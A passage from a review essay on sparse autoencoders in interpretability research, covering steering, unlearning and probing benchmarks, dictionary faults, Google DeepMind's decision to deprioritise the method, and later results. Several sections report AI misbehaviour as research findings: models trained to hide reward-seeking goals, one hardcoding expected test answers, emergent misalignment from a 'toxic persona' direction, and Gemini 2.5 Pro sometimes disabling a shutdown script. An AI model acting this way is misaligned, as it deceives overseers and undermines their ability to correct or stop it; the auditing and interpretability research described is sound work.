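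For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low ratings more weight. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the user asks, therefore scores 0 because it doesn't follow the instruction.

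| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (best variant) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is about the simplest way to find a direction for a concept. The researcher averages the model's activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both detecting the concept and steering the model.

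Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than every method that changed its activations, so steering in general did badly here. Difference in means beat the autoencoder on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half, so the gap between them was smaller than it looks from the averages. The linear probe, which was very good at detection, steered worse than the autoencoder's latents.

When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a latent, instead of relying on the published label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the apparent failure at detection was therefore a failure of automatic labelling. They made the same point, noting that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But even well-chosen latents barely beat a classifier that only counted words, which scored 0.914 without using the model's internals. Choosing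 latents this way did not improve steering, although *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) has since reported much better steering scores with a different way of selecting and labelling them.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing some knowledge from a model, for instance about biological weapons, while leaving the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models, using a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. A model can get a quarter of these right by guessing, so the researchers kept only the questions each model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for one model.

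Their first example worked well. One latent was active on text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. With this latent set to zero whenever it activated, the model still correctly answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, with over 99% confidence. Setting it to about −20 made the model equally confident in a wrong answer. This did little damage to the model's general ability to predict text and none to its answers on unrelated subjects.

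Removing a whole area of knowledge required intervening on 10 to 20 latents at once, which increased the side effects. Farrell and colleagues compared the autoencoder method with an existing method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. At similar levels of forgetting, the autoencoder method did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, though it seemed to do less harm to its prediction of ordinary web text. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve substantially.

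As a control, they also pushed the model along a random latent's direction, instead of the chosen latent's own, each time a chosen latent activated. In one model this worked much worse, which suggests that the original directions mattered. In the other it worked just as well, so the latents may have served only to detect biology, with any large push being enough to disrupt the answer.

### Faults in the dictionaries

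By early 2025 researchers had also identified faults that could explain results like these. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word. One latent in a Google DeepMind autoencoder appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short".

The sparsity penalty causes this because, as with the "red triangle" latent, the penalty is lower for one combined latent than for two separate ones. Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can fold the S direction into the latent for "short" and switch the general latent off for that word, with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption. In a simulation with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another,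 the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

The researchers confirmed that the same thing had happened in the real model. The latent for "short" pointed slightly along the direction for "starts with S", and of all the latents it mattered most for the model's ability to name that word's first letter. When they removed the S component from the latent, this effect disappeared.

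Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries. A missed spelling is harmless, but a latent for deception might have similar exceptions, and nobody could find them by looking at the texts that activate it. Absorption would also help explain why single latents were poor detectors of harmful intent. Smith and colleagues saw grounds for optimism in a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which had reduced the problem substantially.

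Another fault is that dictionaries differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. Only 30% of latents were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in no other. Many of these had good labels, so any single run misses features that another would have found.

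These numbers are much worse than the close matches Anthropic had reported in 2023. Some of the difference comes from the dictionaries' design, since those trained with the original sparsity penalty agreed with each other considerably better than those trained with TopK. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary usefully divides up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses, which rules out the simplest form of enumerative safety.

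Later work has made the disagreement between runs look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the model and dictionary were smaller, and agreement tends to be better in such cases. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable latents hurt reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though each run divided that region differently.

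The autoencoders also continued to lose information in reconstruction. To test whether this mattered for detecting harm, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On out-of-distribution prompts, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned autoencoder. The probes could use every latent at once, so the gap cannot be due to a restriction to a few latents and must come from information that the autoencoder had discarded.

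### Random controls

This makes it puzzling that sparse autoencoders had scored so well on the field's own measures. One way to check a measure is to apply it where there is nothing to find. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. When they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the classifier had learned.

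Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same with sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, randomised the weights in several ways, and trained autoencoders on the results. In many settings, a language model could label the latents of a random network about as well as those of a trained one, and the reconstruction measures were similar. The labelling score dropped to near chance only in a separate control, which fed the trained model a new random representation of each word every time the word appeared.

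Anthropic's 2023 paper had included a similar control, and its autoencoder had passed. The two results are consistent, because Anthropic had used a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues also found a clear difference in their smallest models, though it narrowed as the models grew. A likely reason is that text itself is sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. A latent for a single word is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing.

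But in trained models the latents responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, whereas in random models they mostly remained tied to one word or a few. So the autoencoders picked up something the trained models had learned, and the standard score did not reflect it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) appeared too late to influence Google DeepMind's decision. The researchers left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of only 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They found with these that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text,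 four leading designs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features, but the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them very common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none, although they still reconstructed the activations reasonably well.

On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. In the editing test, researchers might try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

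How damaging these comparisons are depends on what "random" means in each. One version kept the latents' directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third started from random directions and could adjust them, as long as each stayed within about 37 degrees of its starting point. That restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, with a similarity of around 0.02. Moving 37 degrees allows a latent to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point.

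Only the loosely restricted version matched ordinary autoencoders on editing; the two strict versions scored around 0.6. The strict versions also explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the loose version and 85% for an ordinary autoencoder. On detection with a single latent, however, even fixed random directions did as well as learned ones at some settings. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, one will match almost any concept by luck. The results are a strong objection to single-latent detection and a weaker one to the other measures. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

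### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They meant research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) themselves. They planned to turn to other topics, such as how fine-tuning changes a model, but still considered SAEs a useful tool.

The decision was less sweeping than people have often described it. The team wrote that they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and that they did not think others should stop. They could imagine returning if somebody made real progress on the main faults, and they expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, especially for exploring why a model had done something strange. But they were also pessimistic about closely related methods. They thought researchers who continued should spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity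 and reconstruction, and more on understanding what the faults are and how to measure them.

The team also said that their own experiment would not have changed their plans by itself. They based the decision on all the results, including those on sparse probing, steering and unlearning, and on how few successes there were to weigh against them. The successes with proper baselines mostly involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns) in code. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were a major advance, it should have been easier to find tasks on which they outperformed other methods.

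That argument is good, but it depends on several failures being more informative than one, and these failures were not very independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind experiment and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the experiment and the unlearning paper. Only *AxBench*, from a group mostly at Stanford, shared no authors with the DeepMind team. The studies also relied heavily on the same collection of autoencoders, Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had trained, so a flaw in that collection could have caused several of the failures. This is less likely for probing, because Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced their main results on Llama 3.1 with another group's autoencoders.

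However, the people who reported the failures had built and promoted the method, so they had reason to hope for a better result. Neither the overlap in authors nor the shared autoencoders can explain why the early gains disappeared against stronger baselines.

### From failed tasks to a lower priority

Smith and colleagues listed four reasons why the sparse probes might have failed. The concept of harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help. The concept might be simple, but the latents might be too messy to capture it. The dictionary might be missing important directions. Or it might represent misleading patterns in the training data as well as it represents the real ones, so that a sparse probe would not favour the real ones. The team guessed that several of these were true at once.

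If the latents were messy or incomplete, better autoencoders might succeed, which could be a reason for more fundamental research. But eight designs over fourteen months had hardly improved probing, so more work of the same kind did not look promising. If misleading patterns were the problem, people could delete the latents responsible by hand. The team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, which had also improved the linear probe.

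The most awkward possibility is that harmful intent is not a simple concept for the model, because then the experiment provides little evidence about whether autoencoders work. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly objected that even an ideal autoencoder, which finds every feature at a layer without error, might not help a probe win. The task might depend on dozens of features, or on something the model does not represent at that layer, and a probe limited to a few latents would still lose to one that can combine everything weakly related to the answer. The reply was that the results do not matter much to anyone who wants autoencoders only for discovering unknown features. But if autoencoders faithfully capture the model's concepts and these are not the concepts people need, autoencoders are much less useful in practice.

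Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in a public exchange with the team that the probing experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He found this hypothesis interesting but said it could be false even if sparse autoencoders were perfect. He also objected to drawing conclusions only about autoencoders. Using a linear probe purely as a classifier gives no insight into how the model works, so he thought that losing to one suggested the task did not need interpretability. Conmy replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

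Nanda answered that accumulated failures and faults had changed his mind, and that this experiment was a fairly small part of the reason. He would have accepted a result close to the linear probe's, but he thought the gap meant that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. He argued that if researchers justify autoencoders by their usefulness, detecting harmful intent is the kind of task on which they should be useful.

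Marks disagreed more fundamentally about what the method was for. He had never expected a complete and accurate account of a model, and he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a rough and partial version should be useful already. He was content to treat sparse autoencoders as a sophisticated way of clustering activations, loosely tied to the model's internal mechanisms. On this view, absorption and the differences between training runs are not very surprising. But Marks accepted that many people, perhaps most, had been hoping for enumerative safety, and that they did need to change their minds substantially.

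The decision is therefore best supported as a response to the ambitious hope that autoencoders might transform everything else in interpretability. The team thought the field's large investment had made most sense when that seemed possible. The evidence against this hope was good, because the dictionaries were incomplete, they changed from run to run, and their labels had hidden exceptions. The decision is less well supported as a judgement on the modest use that Marks had in mind. Most of the tasks on which autoencoders failed came with labelled examples of exactly what the researchers were looking for, and a supervised method is hard to beat when such examples are available.

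Marks thought the best opportunities lay where such examples are unavailable. His main case was a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. He and his co-authors had used sparse autoencoders to find and remove the latents related to gender, without any data that separated gender from profession. By then this result looked less impressive, because somebody had found that simply deleting certain words from the biographies also works well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but still believed that the approach would prove useful on harder ones. Another participant doubted that such cases would come up often in practice, since a team willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect the missing data instead.

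## Results in favour of sparse autoencoders since the decision

In most of the tests behind the 2025 decision, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, add or remove. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the poor results, because sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. If so, these results are no reason to stop using them for discovery.

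### Known and unknown concepts

A concept is known if it is part of the question, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", and unknown if it is the answer, as in "What makes people click on a news headline?" An unknown concept may still be familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is might not have guessed that it predicts clicks.

The headline task is one of the paper's two main successes. Movva was also the first author of the original study. The method trains an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the latents that best predict engagement, and has a language model describe them. It produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older statistical methods, and raters found them more helpful.

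The other success comes from Anthropic, which used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. Peng and colleagues report that interventions confirmed this, but they do not describe a comparison with a simpler method.

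There are good reasons to expect sparse autoencoders to be more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting or steering known ones. A probe on latents starts with less information than a probe on activations, and prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. An unreliable latent also does much less harm in discovery. Suppose a latent for surprise misses a third of the surprising headlines. It is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, which a researcher can then test by labelling the headlines directly.

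The DeepMind team had already conceded some of this. Defending the decision in 2025, Nanda wrote that most of the good applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses, though he was unsure whether this should be the field's central focus. Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody had anticipated. One can therefore accept the distinction and still think it leaves sparse autoencoders a fairly small role.

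The earlier failures at probing, steering and unlearning all fit the distinction. The faults in the dictionaries fit it less well, because they affect discovery too. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, most designs found fewer than a tenth of the true features, and a researcher can't discover a concept that the dictionary lacks. Newer results have also made the distinction less clear. Some advantages in discovery have shrunk against better baselines, while several of the best new results involve known concepts, a possibility that Peng and colleagues had explicitly left open.

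### Discovery against better baselines

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) tested discovery with unusually good controls. Its co-authors include Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had both signed the DeepMind statement. The paper uses autoencoders to study text instead of the model that reads it. A language model processes each document, and the active latents serve as a list of the concepts the document contains. Comparing how often each latent is active in two collections of documents shows how the collections differ.

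Researchers used the autoencoder method to compare answers from ten leading models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than the other nine. The main baseline, a language model that compared answers in pairs and summarised the differences, found smaller differences on average and cost two to eight times as much. In another test, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method recovered these combinations, whereas a language model found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

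Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on retrieving documents with a stated property, a task where the concept is already known. It matched or beat the baselines on this task too, contrary to what the distinction between known and unknown concepts would suggest.

Two months later, a better baseline caught up on part of this. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the way a language model looks for differences between two models' behaviour. It then did about as well as an autoencoder method and usually found more abstract differences. Nanda is an author of this paper as well. The comparison covered how interesting and abstract the differences were and how well they generalised, so the advantage in cost may survive. But finding unexpected differences between models is exactly what autoencoders should be good at, and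 a tie is a disappointing result. The same goes for flaws in datasets, which an ordinary probe also exposed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

### Auditing for hidden goals

For alignment, the most important kind of discovery is that a model has a hidden goal. In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could make such a discovery. They trained a model to pursue reward by exploiting flaws in how its training assigned reward, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of auditors who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

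The DeepMind team mentioned this work as an example of debugging that autoencoders might help with. However, Marks himself reported that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that researchers could understand training data without interpretability more easily than they had realised. The game showed that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence that they need autoencoders to do so.

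A game with human teams is also hard to repeat, because the auditors can't forget the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which Marks co-authored, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and each trained not to confess. The agent could chat with each model and, depending on the experiment, use one additional tool. It had 16 attempts per model with each tool and could make ten guesses per attempt.

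With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

The best case for sparse autoencoders was a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose latents pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts. This model was also one of the twelve on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, so even the improvement to 8 may overstate the autoencoder's usefulness.

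The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, was partly to blame. One audited model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same latents. Also, the hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, and nobody knows how closely models trained this way resemble one that develops a hidden goal by itself.

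### Persona features

The most impressive use of autoencoders since the decision has been in research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an autoencoder to investigate why.

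"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer, to find latents that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers took the thousand latents with the largest increases, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving the model coherent. The strongest, a "toxic persona" latent, responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

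This suggests that the model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the bad ones because they make such advice more likely. Strengthening them would also bring out the rest of their behaviour.

The latent also gave early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the latent's activity rose substantially at 5% bad data, while the standard test still showed no misalignment. The test showed misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

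Wang and colleagues say they made progress more quickly with autoencoders than with simpler methods of finding directions, though simpler methods do seem able to find a direction that controls the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who studied activations directly and found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. The autoencoder contributed readable latents, which pointed to villains and sarcasm as the likely source. Peng and colleagues would predict this kind of contribution.

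The audit was also fairly easy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They knew about the misbehaviour beforehand and could grade it automatically, and after such narrow fine-tuning it was probably one of the largest changes in the model. They partly addressed this by ranking the latents again without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read through. But they still had to know what the misbehaviour was to show that these latents caused it.

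In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single latent made as many as 62% of its responses misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results are stronger evidence for the persona explanation than for preferring autoencoders to other methods.

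Anthropic also still uses the method in its safety work. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call it valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour and mention its use in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes that model's testing. They also find it unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. They address this by averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder.

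In one example, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The ordinary latents responded to digits and arithmetic, while the top turn-averaged latent was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged descriptions 77% of the time, though they were worse at telling one turn from another. The comparison was only with ordinary autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether having a language model read the transcript would have worked as well.

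### Steering again

Two groups have argued that *AxBench* made autoencoders look worse at steering than they are, because it used the wrong latents. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), the latents that best detect a concept in the input are seldom the ones that best produce it in the output. For example, strengthening a latent that was active on the word "primary" didn't make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". But strengthening a latent for hair in a later layer led to a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

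To find latents of the second kind, they first work out which words a latent's direction should promote. They then strongly amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measure whether those words become more likely. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples. The table shows the resulting *AxBench* scores for Gemma 2 9B, on a scale from 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues supplied the scores for the other methods.

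| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Latents with a high output score (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latents without the filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |

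The filter accounts for only part of the improvement. At layer 31, latents scored 0.387 without it, compared with 0.140 in the original benchmark, so most of the gain there must come from another difference in the setup. The comparison also favours the autoencoder, because removing a latent removes its concept from the test, while the other methods are scored on all 500 concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen went further in May 2026 and replaced the labels as well. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They treated each latent as a detector and matched it to the tag it predicted best. They removed rare tags, as well as latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, while *AxBench*, by their account, had used one strength for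 all.

On several forums, steering with these latents did about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. LoReFT scores considerably higher than LoRA, so "close to fine-tuning" means close to one of the weaker fine-tuning methods. Prompting remained better than both.

The labels and the selection of latents both seem to have mattered. In the new setup, random latents with their published labels did about as badly as in *AxBench*. The selected latents did better than random ones even with their published labels, and the filter for output scores made only a modest difference. But the concepts had also become easier, and prompting scores rose too, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is simpler to follow than many of the published labels. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels alone would not explain why steering nearly caught up with prompting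 on the rating for including the concept. That is a fair point, although their procedure only tests concepts for which it has already found a good latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that many directions in the dictionary have the effects their names describe. They used the tags only to choose and name latents, and the directions came from unsupervised training. This matters because a large part of autoencoders' original appeal was that they need no labels. Someone with thousands of tagged posts about baseball could also compute a difference in means from those posts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run that comparison, so their result doesn't show that an autoencoder is the best way to steer when labels are available. They call steering a form of controlled damage and see its main use in research.

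Other studies did compare methods given the same labelled examples. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered with groups of latents. To make up for feature splitting, they added neighbouring latents that point in similar directions. On Llama 2 7B, their best version made text less toxic 85% of the time, compared with 68% for a difference in means and 71% for a probe's direction. On Gemma 2 2B the advantage was much smaller, and on one of the three tasks it disappeared. The comparison did not include prompting.

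The best practical result is a defence against jailbreaks. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared a model's latents on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. They selected the latents that shifted consistently and pushed them back while the model was in use. Across four models and thirteen attacks, this gave a better balance between safety and general ability than the same kind of steering on raw activations. It also held up better against unfamiliar attacks. A fine-tuning defence reached higher safety on three of the four models, but it used about twice as much training data and did not let the user adjust the balance.

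Stopping jailbreaks is a very clear case of acting on a known concept, so this result fits the distinction badly. Assogba and colleagues also point out that, once they have chosen the latents and the strength, the intervention only adds one fixed direction to the activations. The autoencoder is needed only to find that direction. The direction it gave apparently worked better than the one found by averaging. It often combined tens or hundreds of latents, which may be why experiments with single latents had looked so poor.

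### Whether the field overcorrected

Some researchers had moved on before most of these results appeared. Garriga-Alonso writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that Lee Sharkey's group, which had helped introduce the method, gave it up for theoretical reasons and began breaking down a model's weights instead of its activations. Arthur Conmy wrote in 2025 that autoencoders were still underperforming relative to the field's investment. But the literature kept growing, and some sceptics contributed to it. Nanda helped write both the case for autoencoders in text analysis and the paper in which a simpler method matched an autoencoder method.

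Garriga-Alonso thinks the field overcorrected. People now tell him that sparse autoencoders don't work and imply that he should work on something else. He attributes much of the earlier enthusiasm to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers Nanda had mentored, and says the DeepMind statement seems to have been the turning point. If he is right, people may have both adopted and abandoned the method because of who recommended doing so.

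He argues that autoencoders already work tolerably well and are the best attempt so far at finding a model's concepts. When researchers trace how a model produces an answer, they can include whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct as a separate "error" component. If that component matters, they know that the latents have missed something. He reads the random-network results of Heap and colleagues mainly as evidence against automatic labelling. He also suggests several improvements to autoencoders, such as using earlier words in the text to decide which latents should be active. He admits that autoencoders did not help his own research, because he studied small networks that he could analyse by hand.

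The argument is persuasive against the claim that autoencoders don't work, but less so as a reason to make them a priority again. Garriga-Alonso believes that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind doubted that a definite set of concepts exists, and the newer results don't settle that question. They had also expected some successes, but warned that one might not carry over to less carefully chosen cases, and that even several might not justify the cost of training autoencoders and doing the research.

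That reply is stronger against developing new autoencoders than against using existing ones. Jiang, Arad, Jørgensen, Assogba and their colleagues all used dictionaries that others had trained and released. Most of the work was already done, and a method can be worth using at that point even if the field put too many resources into creating it.

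## The change of research goals at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped its basic research on sparse autoencoders. By December it had also dropped that research's larger goal of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and urged more researchers to do the same. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

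The failures of sparse autoencoders were a reason to doubt the larger goal of completely explaining a network, but not a conclusive one. A complete explanation requires some way of breaking the network into understandable parts. Sparse autoencoders were the most popular candidate, but somebody could still find a better one.

### Why DeepMind's team changed its goal

Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with what ambitious interpretability, including their own work, had achieved. Some of the obstacles they describe have little to do with sparse autoencoders. When researchers switch off part of a network to find out what it does, other parts often compensate, so the result is misleading. Newer models also write long chains of thought and use tools, so one decision can depend on thousands of passes through the network, and explaining a single pass explains very little of the decision.

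The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders showed "no signs of going away". Larger dictionaries kept capturing new concepts in what smaller ones had failed to reconstruct, which suggests the error was not just noise.

The team's overall impression was that a network has some clear structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers had made progress in explaining the clear structure but very little in explaining the rest. If that is right, partial explanations can be useful now, but a complete one may not be possible for a long time.

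Models had also become better subjects for safety research. By 2025, some recognised when they were being tested, cheated to earn reward or showed hints of scheming. Researchers could study these behaviours directly instead of hoping that general knowledge about small models would help. They had also become better at training a model to have a known hidden goal and checking whether their tools could find it.

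The team admits that it made mistakes in its work on sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. It hoped to get an interpretable representation of any activation, and judged its progress mainly by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether that hope was realistic. Better designs lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low it had to be, or what a dictionary with slightly lower error could be used for. Nanda made the same admission about the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the statement appeared.

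The team learned far more from its probing experiment because it had made a falsifiable prediction, which mostly failed.

This is a criticism of how the team measured progress. It doesn't by itself count against the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, because a team with that goal could have tested its autoencoders on practical tasks from the start.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

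The team's remedy starts from the goal of a good outcome from AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Researchers then choose a North Star, the team's term for a stepping stone towards that outcome, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers also need a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star.

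A proxy task is much like a downstream task, but it should also be connected to something that matters for safety, whereas success on a downstream task may show only that an idea is true. Success on a proxy task should persuade the researcher that the larger problem has become easier. The task can test understanding. For example, if researchers think that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, they should be able to make the model comply by removing that direction.

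Nanda and colleagues still allow for curiosity-driven research, but they recommend limiting it, ideally to about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task to check the findings. They also recommend trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought before anything more complicated.

They had done this themselves with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the team read the model's chain of thought, it seemed confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

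This took little effort, and a prediction based on the hypothesis came true. But the hypothesis may not explain shutdown resistance in general, because Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The method also depends on the chain of thought being informative, which researchers can't assume.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

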